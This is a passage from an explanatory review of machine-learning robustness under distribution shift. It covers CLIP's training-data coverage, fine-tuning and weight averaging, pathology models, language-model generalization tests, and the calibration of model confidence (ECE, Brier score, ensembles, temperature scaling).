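After this step, each test image was no closer to the web data than to ImageNet. For ImageNet Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images, and CLIP's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ImageNet would score about 14%. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%, and on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet it barely changed.

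But the rule left many drawings in the training data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the rule removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and other images with simplified textures) or ambiguous. They used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort other LAION images, with thresholds strict enough that 98% of the images assigned to a category belonged there. At least 6.4% of the images in the previous study's reduced dataset, about 11 million, were renditions.

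They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. Many of the usual test sets also mixed photographs and renditions, so they tested the models on cleaned versions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Tests on photographs | Tests on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |
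| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them but was slightly more accurate on photographs than when trained on the random sample, so a generally worse training set can't explain the loss. The ratio between the first two rows stayed about the same when the researchers used as few as 4 million images, so they expect it to hold for larger datasets. Clear renditions made up only an estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample, yet CLIP did almost as well with it as with sets that had far more. However, the random sample also contained many ambiguous images.

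The two studies are compatible, because CLIP needs pictures in a similar style to the test images but not near-copies of them. It may learn what a sketch looks like from sketches of cats and what a dog looks like from photographs, and combine the two to recognize a sketch of a dog. The 2023 study raises this possibility but does not test it. Photographs do help with accuracy on renditions, since models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

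The 2024 study's description of the generalization of models trained on web data as an illusion is fair for renditions but goes too far for the other shifts. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as those trained on the full web collection, and much more than ImageNet models. The web photographs presumably include many unusual angles and cluttered rooms, so coverage may explain this result too, but none of these studies tested that by removing such photographs.

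A user who wants to classify sketches does not need to know whether a model generalizes to them or saw millions of them in training. The distinction matters for images that are rare on the web, such as slides from one particular hospital, because good results on sketches give little reason to expect good results on those images.

### What fine-tuning does to the gain

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on labelled examples of a task because this makes it more accurate on that task. The table gives the large CLIP model's accuracy, in percent, before and after its developers fitted a new final layer on ImageNet, with figures from Wortsman and colleagues.

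| Test set | Zero-shot | After fitting a new final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.3 | 71.8 |

The model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by 5.8 points to 75.9%, but the rough line predicts 75.5% for an ordinary model with 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Effective robustness therefore fell from about 6 points to 0.4. On the other four test sets, the model's accuracy fell.

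Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked this process by testing models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. The models were image classifiers with no text encoder, pretrained on up to 300 million labelled images. Their effective robustness rose and then declined, while their accuracy on both the original and the shifted data kept improving. By the end of fine-tuning, the gain in effective robustness had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

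The peak was higher for larger models, for larger and more varied pretraining data, and for fine-tuning on harder examples. At the peak, the models correctly classified 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep this advantage at high accuracy, but none worked.

They also tested one of their classifiers without any fine-tuning, by matching its original categories to ImageNet's. It was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than CLIP but had as much effective robustness. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's robustness does not come from the text.

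Training only the final layer does not reliably prevent the loss of robustness, and it can do worse than fine-tuning the whole network. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies on six domains, such as photographs and quick drawings. Fine-tuning the whole network gave the highest out-of-distribution score, 73%, and training only the final layer gave the lowest, 61%. These scores do not contradict the decline that Andreassen and colleagues measured, because a score as high as 73% can't be effective robustness in Taori and colleagues' sense. Effective robustness is accuracy on new data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts, and a fully fine-tuned model can be more accurate on new domains without exceeding that prediction.

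### Which gains survive

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, suggest why the gain disappears on some test sets and persists on others. They distinguish shifts that introduce something new, such as night-time photographs after training on daytime ones, from shifts that only change how familiar things occur together. Pretraining can help with the first kind but not the second.

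They prove this for logistic regression. Suppose that all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace W, which means that some directions in the space of features never vary. The loss on an example (x, y), with y = ±1, is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Its gradient with respect to the weights w is x multiplied by a number, so it always lies in W. Gradient descent therefore never changes the part of w that is perpendicular to W. If the loss has a minimum, and the steps are of a suitable size, training ends at

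ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W)

Here w_init is the vector of weights from pretraining, and w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. If all the fine-tuning photographs were taken in daylight, the model keeps whatever it learned about darkness in pretraining. But if surgical ink appears in the skin cancer images and predicts the label, the fine-tuning data determine how much weight the ink receives, however good the pretraining was.

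Neural networks are more complicated, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea by altering ImageNet. In two experiments, the test images contained nothing new. One reversed or removed a correlation between a colour tint and the label, and the other changed how common the classes were. In two more experiments, they added tints absent from training or turned the images upside down. Fine-tuned versions of CLIP and another pretrained model had almost no effective robustness to the first two changes, but had substantial effective robustness to the last two.

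They also compared 55 pretrained models after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and had been trained on 2 billion image–text pairs. Some had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, but none had more than 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, whose photographs look much like ImageNet's. This fits what Andreassen and colleagues saw at the end of fine-tuning.

Pretraining thus does not replace the methods for known groups, which address the kind of bias it leaves in place. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that combining the two can bring benefits from both. Pretraining can also reduce the amount of data needed to remove a bias. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on 64 carefully balanced photographs produced a more robust hair-colour classifier than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA. So few photographs can't show much variety, but the model had already seen varied images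 in pretraining.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to keep much of what fine-tuning destroys. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning. If θ₀ is the list of weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ the list after fine-tuning, the final model uses

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

where α lies between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either of the originals.

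When only the final layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, because the outputs are linear in that layer's weights. The benefit then seems to come from the models making different mistakes. The two kinds of averaging are not the same when the whole network has changed, and averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a network no better than an untrained one. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues cannot fully explain why.

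WiSE-FT was 4 to 6 points more accurate than earlier approaches on the five ImageNet shifts, and it raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. The table gives its gains over ordinary fine-tuning, in percentage points, on six further shifts with α = 0.5.

| Shift | Gain |
|---|---|
| Satellite images from later years | 3.5 |
| Animal photos from new cameras | 6.2 |
| First replication of the CIFAR-10 test set | 1.7 |
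| Second replication of the CIFAR-10 test set | 2.1 |
| Neighbouring video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 9.0 |
| Neighbouring video frames, YTBB-Robust | 23.2 |

Accuracy on the original distribution never fell by more than 0.3 points. The gain on animal photos is more than three times CORAL's gain on the same benchmark, although the two methods started from very different models.

WiSE-FT also makes it easier to choose a model. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in the fine-tuning settings could considerably alter accuracy under shift, and that accuracy on the original distribution did not show which settings were best. Averaging made the choice of settings matter less, and α = 0.5 was close to the best value in a range of experiments, so a developer can use WiSE-FT without any data from the new distribution.

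By that criterion, WiSE-FT is one of the more successful robustness methods. But it can only preserve robustness that came from the pretraining data. It also needs a starting model that can already do the task, and many pretrained image models have no text encoder and so no zero-shot classifier. For these, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) first trains a final layer on the frozen network, then averages the resulting model with a fully fine-tuned one.

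### Pathology foundation models

Specialist models for microscope slides are a harder test of whether broad pretraining provides robustness, because the web contains few such slides and developers must collect them from hospitals. In tests on four datasets, Yajnik and colleagues found twelve such models more robust than two older ResNets. They left each pretrained network unchanged and trained only a final layer to recognize tumour tissue.

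For the first test, they searched for the most damaging version of changes such as noise, staining, blur and rotation, up to a limit that they raised step by step. They scored each model by its average ROC-AUC over these limits:

PPI = ∫₀¹ AUC(τ) dτ

Here τ is the limit, scaled from 0 to 1. The foundation models scored about 0.8 to 1.0 under blur, rotation and cropping, and between 0.6 and 0.75 under changes in staining. Under noise, compression and changes in brightness, they scored about 0.4 to 0.6, which is close to random guessing. These scores are lower than ordinary noise would produce because the test searches for the worst case.

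The second test imitated a move to unfamiliar data. Yajnik and colleagues grouped the images of each class into five clusters with similar features, trained on four clusters and tested on the fifth. They compared the results with those from a random split of the same images. The mean drop in ROC-AUC ranged from 0.02 to 0.23 across datasets. The better foundation models lost about 0.07 on average, while some of the smaller ones and the ResNets lost up to 0.36.

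The loss of 0.23 probably overstates the effect of the shift. In that dataset, a random split puts patches from the same patient and slide in both the training and test data, which inflates the score used for comparison. The clusters are also not hospitals, so a cluster might contain an unusual type of tissue, and the test would then measure something other than a change of laboratory.

Larger models were not consistently better. Robustness to altered images levelled off at around 300 to 600 million parameters. Accuracy on the unfamiliar clusters levelled off at around 600 million and declined slightly beyond that, and its correlation with model size was weak (0.22) and not statistically significant. Yajnik and colleagues conclude that the variety and quality of the pretraining data matter more than size. The results for CLIP make this plausible, but their comparison can't establish it, because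 the models differed in data, architecture and training method all at once.

The benchmark PathoROB offers a more informative test because it includes real differences between hospitals, with 28 types of tissue and cancer from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index measures whether images that a model represents as similar share a biological type or merely come from the same centre. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses this index to evaluate fine-tuned versions of ten pathology models. Developers still need to fine-tune for this purpose after pretraining on slides from many sources, which suggests that broad data alone have not made the models robust to differences between hospitals. The geospatial models discussed earlier also gained no particular protection from specialised pretraining.

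### Language models

It is hard even to say which data are out of distribution for large language models, because developers of the leading models train them on vast collections of text and rarely disclose what the text contains. Researchers could search LAION for sketches because it is public, but they could not search the 400 million images used to train the original CLIP, which OpenAI did not release.

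Access to the training data would not settle whether a test set is out of distribution. When Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues considered removing all sketches from LAION, they asked whether tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs count as sketches. They could not identify a separate domain for ImageNet-A. Text raises the same difficulty. A newly written algebra problem is a new string of words, but the training data may contain thousands of problems that differ from it only in their numbers. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" even for CLIP, and call ImageNet the "reference distribution" because the zero-shot model was not trained on it.

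General statements about language models under shift often have little evidence behind them. The 2025 survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* states that these models cope with mild changes in wording or style but can fail abruptly with another language or highly specialised jargon. This is plausible, but the survey's example of a measured decline is WILDS, where most of the tasks involve images.

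One solution is to define the shift relative to something researchers or developers can observe. They can study changes in the prompts people send, as *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) does, or they can fine-tune a model on data they have chosen and test it on data that differ in a known way.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) applies the second approach to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The experiments used two open models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, and artificial tasks whose parts the researchers could recombine. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

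| Test tasks | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training tasks | 100 | 100 |
| New compositions | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| Partly or wholly outside the training distribution | 0 | 0 |

The models also did poorly when the number of reasoning steps changed, and their accuracy fell as the researchers added noise to the prompt format. The paper concludes that the models had learned a narrow template from the training tasks instead of a general procedure, and that limited model size does not explain the failure.

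The first conclusion fits the data well. The second is too strong, since both models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Exact matching is also strict, scoring an answer with one wrong character the same as nonsense. And the experiment shows what the models learned from a narrow set of tasks rather than what broad pretraining enables a language model to do. CLIP lost accuracy on drawings after training on ImageNet, and training on these narrow tasks may have had a similar effect.

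In a newer experiment with school mathematics, reported in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000. They chose the problems at random for the baseline, and by topic, complexity or size of the answer to create a shift. They tested every model on GSM8K, a standard set of word problems. The number of training problems and the test stayed the same, so a difference in accuracy can't come from less data or harder test questions.

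The design tests only a mild shift, as the paper partly acknowledges, because the two collections belong to the same family of problems. The models may also have seen every topic and answer size in pretraining. If so, a small loss would show that a narrow fine-tuning set did little harm, but not that the model could handle mathematics it had never seen.

Weight averaging can also help language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of an early and a late version of a model from the same fine-tuning run. The late version is more accurate on a single attempt, but its answers are less varied. After fine-tuning on a general set of reasoning examples, the averaged model was more likely to solve a problem from AIME24, a mathematics competition, at least once in several attempts. Reinforcement learning also reached higher accuracy with less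 data when it started from the averaged model. The aim was to vary the answers rather than to improve accuracy under shift, but in both cases averaging recovered an ability that fine-tuning had weakened.

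## Can a model's confidence be trusted under shift?

A model's confidence usually can't be trusted under shift unless someone has checked it on data from the new conditions. When data change, confidence tends to fall more slowly than accuracy, so the model becomes overconfident. Averaging several networks helps, and some newer image models are better calibrated than older ones, but no method has reliably kept confidence in line with accuracy under large shifts. None of the training methods described so far prevents every loss of accuracy, but if confidence fell along with accuracy, users would at least know which predictions to check.

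### Two measures of calibration

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort n predictions into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σₛ (|Bₛ|/n) · |acc(Bₛ) − conf(Bₛ)|

Suppose a network labels ten tissue patches as tumour or normal. It is 90% confident in five answers, of which four are right, and 60% confident in the other five, of which two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each group holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

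If the network had assigned 60% confidence to all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, because six of the ten are right. But its confidence would no longer help a pathologist choose which answers to recheck.

The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the probabilities and what turned out to be true:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

Here pᵢₖ is the probability of class k for example i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. With two classes, a right answer at 90% confidence contributes 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 and a wrong one contributes 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. At 60% confidence, the contributions are 0.32 and 0.72. The contributions from the ten patches add up to 4.50, so the score is 0.45. Stating 60% every time gives 0.48, which is worse even though it is perfectly calibrated.

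The Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. The score also splits into three parts:

Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

For the ten patches, this is 0.48 − 0.08 + 0.05. Uncertainty is the score a model would get by always stating the average accuracy as its confidence. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the bins, and reliability measures the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Some studies count only the squared error for the chosen answer, which halves the score when there are two classes.

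### Four ways to improve confidence

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that this correction worked surprisingly well on most datasets. A network computes a score zₖ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

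pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1. After training, developers choose the value that gives the highest probability to the true labels of held-out examples. With two classes whose scores differ by 3, the confidence is 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

The other three methods average several predictions. If the predictions disagree about an unfamiliar input, the average is less confident than its parts.

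- Dropout sampling randomly switches off some of the network's units each time it makes a prediction, and averages the results of many passes.
- Variational inference learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. To make a prediction, it draws several sets of weights and averages their outputs.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities, and its cost grows in proportion to the number of networks.

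Dropout sampling and variational inference can also be limited to the network's last layer, which is much cheaper.

### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison of these methods under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Their main image tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They also rotated and moved handwritten digits.

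For advertising, they used the Criteo dataset, in which a model uses 13 numerical and 26 categorical features to predict whether a user will click on an ad. They created a shift by replacing each categorical feature with a random value with some probability, and increased the shift by raising that probability. This roughly imitates the way categories appear and disappear over time.

Unlike the other tests, the text and genomics tests included examples from classes absent from training. A text classifier learned ten newsgroup topics and then received posts on ten others. A genomics classifier learned ten classes of bacteria and received DNA sequences from 60 others. The classifiers could not label these examples correctly, so the tests measure only whether their confidence drops on them, as it should.

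Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the shift increased. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the shifted versions of each dataset. Each ensemble had ten networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th | Clicks, median | Clicks, 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
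| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Variational, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.162 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

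On ImageNet, the plain network's median expected calibration error (ECE) was more than 1.9 times the ensemble's 75th-percentile ECE, and temperature scaling's 75th-percentile ECE was more than twice the ensemble's. Temperature scaling did well on clean images and under slight shifts, but its ECE rose considerably as the corruption became stronger. Developers choose the temperature once, on clean data, but heavily blurred images need a much higher one.

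On the click data, temperature scaling worsened calibration and slightly raised the median Brier score, from 0.385 to 0.391. Ensembles did not improve the expected calibration error either, but they had the best median Brier score, 0.366, partly because they distinguished better between users who would click and users who would not.

The two measures also give different results for dropout sampling on ImageNet. Its median ECE was less than half the plain network's, but its predictions were worse overall, with a median Brier score of 0.754 compared with 0.733. Ensembles had the lowest median Brier score on both image datasets.

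Variational inference shows how misleading a small benchmark can be. On the handwritten digits, it was the least accurate method on ordinary test images but gave by far the best predictions under strong shift. It performed poorly on the click data, and Ovadia and colleagues struggled to get it working on ImageNet.

On text and genomics, ensembles again did best. But when the genomics test mixed familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right on less than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence. On text, the last-layer methods did worse than the plain network and made more confident errors.

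Ensembles do not need to be very large. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, although ensembles of up to 50 were somewhat better. To check whether the extra capacity explained the benefit, the researchers doubled the number of filters in a single network, but this did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and strong shifts.

Most of the shifts were synthetic, and the medians summarize results for a chosen set of corruptions and strengths, so they don't show how badly calibrated a model will be at a new hospital. The study included some unaltered data from new sources, but these examples belonged to classes the models hadn't been trained on, so it didn't test calibration under a natural shift with familiar classes.

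### Do ensembles offer more than a larger network?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, questioned the usual explanation for the success of ensembles, which is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar data. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction f as U(f) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. For an ensemble,

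U(average prediction) = average U of the members + variance between the members

For example, if one network gives tumour a probability of 90% and another 50%, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction is 70%, with an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference between 0.42 and 0.34, 0.08, is the variance of the networks' predictions, summed over the two classes.

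The networks in the ensemble disagreed more on shifted images. But among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the amount of disagreement was almost the same for familiar and shifted images. So the extra disagreement seems to arise because shifted data contain more images on which each network is already uncertain.

They then compared ensembles of four networks with many single networks, including 137 trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. Under shift, the ensembles had no better accuracy, Brier score or calibration than single networks that performed similarly on familiar data, so the ensembles had no effective robustness in Taori and colleagues' terms. For calibration, the comparison used a squared version of the ECE, because a single network's ordinary ECE on familiar data hardly predicted its ECE on shifted data.

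One larger network and one ensemble of four small ResNets had the same Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a replication of its test set. Both improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the replication.

This result is compatible with the failure of the wider networks in the 2019 study. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on familiar data, and doubling the width of one design doesn't necessarily produce a network that good. They acknowledge that such a network is not always easy to train. An ensemble is therefore a dependable but computationally demanding way to get a better model, and disagreement among its members gives no special warning of shift.

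### Newer image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 180 image models from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, newer architectures that do not use convolutions, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated, and their calibration worsened more slowly as corruption increased. The families ranked in roughly the same order on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R.

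Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated under shift. More pretraining data raised accuracy but did not consistently improve calibration. For one ResNet design, the expected calibration error on ordinary images after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with 1.3 million pretraining images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. The researchers suspect that architecture matters more, though the model families also differed in other ways.

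They also showed that the ECE can be unreliable. With few predictions in each bin, random variation makes the gaps between confidence and accuracy look larger than they are, and this bias is greater for less accurate models. In one family of ResNets, more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depending only on the number of bins. Comparisons between models with very different accuracy therefore need a second measure, such as the Brier score.

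A model with worse calibration can be the better choice if it is more accurate. Minderer and colleagues compared a large ResNet with a smaller one whose expected calibration error was 0.009 lower but whose classification error rate was 8 percentage points higher. They assumed that users could set aside the least confident predictions for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless users set aside more than about 70% of the images.

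*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three still newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for a less accurate vision transformer. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the three older ones.

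In both groups, confidence rose relative to accuracy. For the underconfident models, this brought confidence closer to accuracy, so their lower ECE under shift comes partly from two errors cancelling out. Correcting the underconfidence on ordinary images can therefore leave a model overconfident under shift. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE under the two strongest levels of corruption by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with the unscaled model.

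The newer models' advantage did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers on four biomedical image datasets, regardless of the models' generation.

### Natural shifts

A broader study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), covered the natural shifts missing from the synthetic tests. The researchers trained 420 models for eight tasks, using images that included the tumour patches and camera-trap photos from WILDS, as well as mammograms, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from different equipment.

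Models fine-tuned from foundation models were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both on familiar data and under shift. Minderer and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining, while this comparison was between models with and without it, so the finding doesn't contradict their earlier result. Ensembling also helped, and ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results. Calibrating each member before averaging worked better than calibrating the finished ensemble.

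For single models, the most effective correction was to add a small number of irrelevant images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration data. Newer calibration methods designed for shift did not necessarily beat simple ones with the same extra images. Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data, so a developer has to decide how much of that loss to accept without knowing how large the shift will be.

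Roschewitz and colleagues confirm that ensembles improve calibration outside synthetic tests, and show that foundation models help too. But a model can be better calibrated than others and still have very large calibration errors.

### Blood cells and satellite images in 2026

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) took 15 pretrained image models, left them unchanged, and trained a simple classifier on each one's features to recognize five types of white blood cell. All the training images came from one dataset. They tested the classifiers on held-out images from that dataset and on three other datasets made with different equipment, including one made with a smartphone attached to a microscope.

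On the dataset used for training, macro F1 was 0.98 or higher and the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.004. On the other three datasets, macro F1 fell by 34–72% and the average ECE rose to 0.35. The first test set may have contained cells from the same patients as the training data, in which case 0.004 would understate the calibration error on new patients. The 0.35 was measured on the other datasets, so it doesn't depend on how the researchers split the first one.

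Temperature scaling lowered the ECE only from 0.35 to 0.32. The classifiers were already well calibrated on the data used to choose the temperature, so the chosen value was close to 1 and left their confidence almost unchanged. A temperature chosen with labelled images from the new dataset lowered the ECE to 0.07. Most of the error was therefore overconfidence that a single number could correct, but finding that number required labelled images from the new equipment.

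The researchers also adjusted the features using unlabelled images from the new dataset, allowing for the different frequencies of the cell types. Combined with the original temperature, this reduced the ECE to 0.25. Simulated changes in staining did not reproduce the failure. One family of blood-cell models was insensitive to the simulated changes but did badly on real images from another scanner, so a synthetic test would have made these models seem more robust than they were.

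The results for satellite images were similar, although the shifts were synthetic. *Beyond Accuracy* tested 16 pretrained models under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, again training only a simple classifier on their features. On clean images, geospatial and general-purpose models were about equally well calibrated, with average ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. At the third of five levels of cloud, the average rose to 0.400 for the geospatial models and 0.241 for the general-purpose ones. Specialised pretraining was associated with more overconfidence, though the two groups also differed in architecture and size.

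None of the usual remedies solved the problem:

- Temperature scaling on clean images changed the geospatial models' ECE under the same level of cloud from 0.400 to 0.403.
- Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors, and for one model they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. Their five members shared the same pretrained features and differed only in the final classifier, so this was a weaker test than the one with fully separate networks in 2019.
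- A Gaussian process, which replaces the final classifier with a distribution over possible functions, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud. It also tripled the ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

Calibration on clean images barely predicted calibration under cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07 between the two at the third level. Minderer and colleagues had found much more agreement between ImageNet and its shifted versions. A developer therefore can't assume that the best-calibrated model in one test will also be the best calibrated in another.

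The gain in accuracy from discarding the least confident 10% of predictions fell to zero as cloud and noise increased. Some of this decline was unavoidable, because average accuracy under the heaviest cloud was 15%, and even discarding only wrong predictions would have raised it to just about 17%. But a measure that covers every possible discard rate, for which lower is better, also worsened, from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud.

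Researchers working on geospatial foundation models have largely overlooked whether a model's confidence can be trusted under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* examined 152 papers on these models, and none reported a measure of calibration.

### How later training affects language models

Developers can read a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or users can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. Both measures depend on how developers trained the model after pretraining.

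In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the actual continuation. This is another proper scoring rule, so miscalibrated probabilities raise the loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this idea from single pieces of text to the meaning of whole answers. Its theory predicts that a pretrained model will be calibrated on data like its training data if it can tell, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each answer. The theory does not predict this for models trained with reinforcement learning, and it predicts that step-by-step reasoning can also disrupt calibration.

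*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect on six open models using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. It compared each pretrained model with the version its developers had trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the ECE of the larger model in each of the three families.

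| Model | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Across all six models, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but increased the expected calibration error by 0.131. The chat format added another 0.027. This was partly because the models assigned higher confidence to their own answers. When the researchers attributed the same answer to the user, average confidence was 16 to 27 points lower, depending on how they measured it.

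The type of later training affects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared two further training steps for Qwen3 models that had already undergone reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on correct examples of the model's own reasoning gave an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034, while more reinforcement learning gave 0.135, so the damage to calibration is at least partly reversible. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers doesn't penalize a model for being too sure of a wrong one.

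The tests developers use to judge their models may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give no credit for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who train for high scores on such tests will therefore encourage guessing.

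### The stated confidence of recent language models

Some recent models state their confidence quite accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place could answer. Its Brier score counted only the squared error for the chosen answer, so guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected score of 0.1875.

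Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. The scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, but Flash-Lite's poor score came largely from high confidence in wrong answers.

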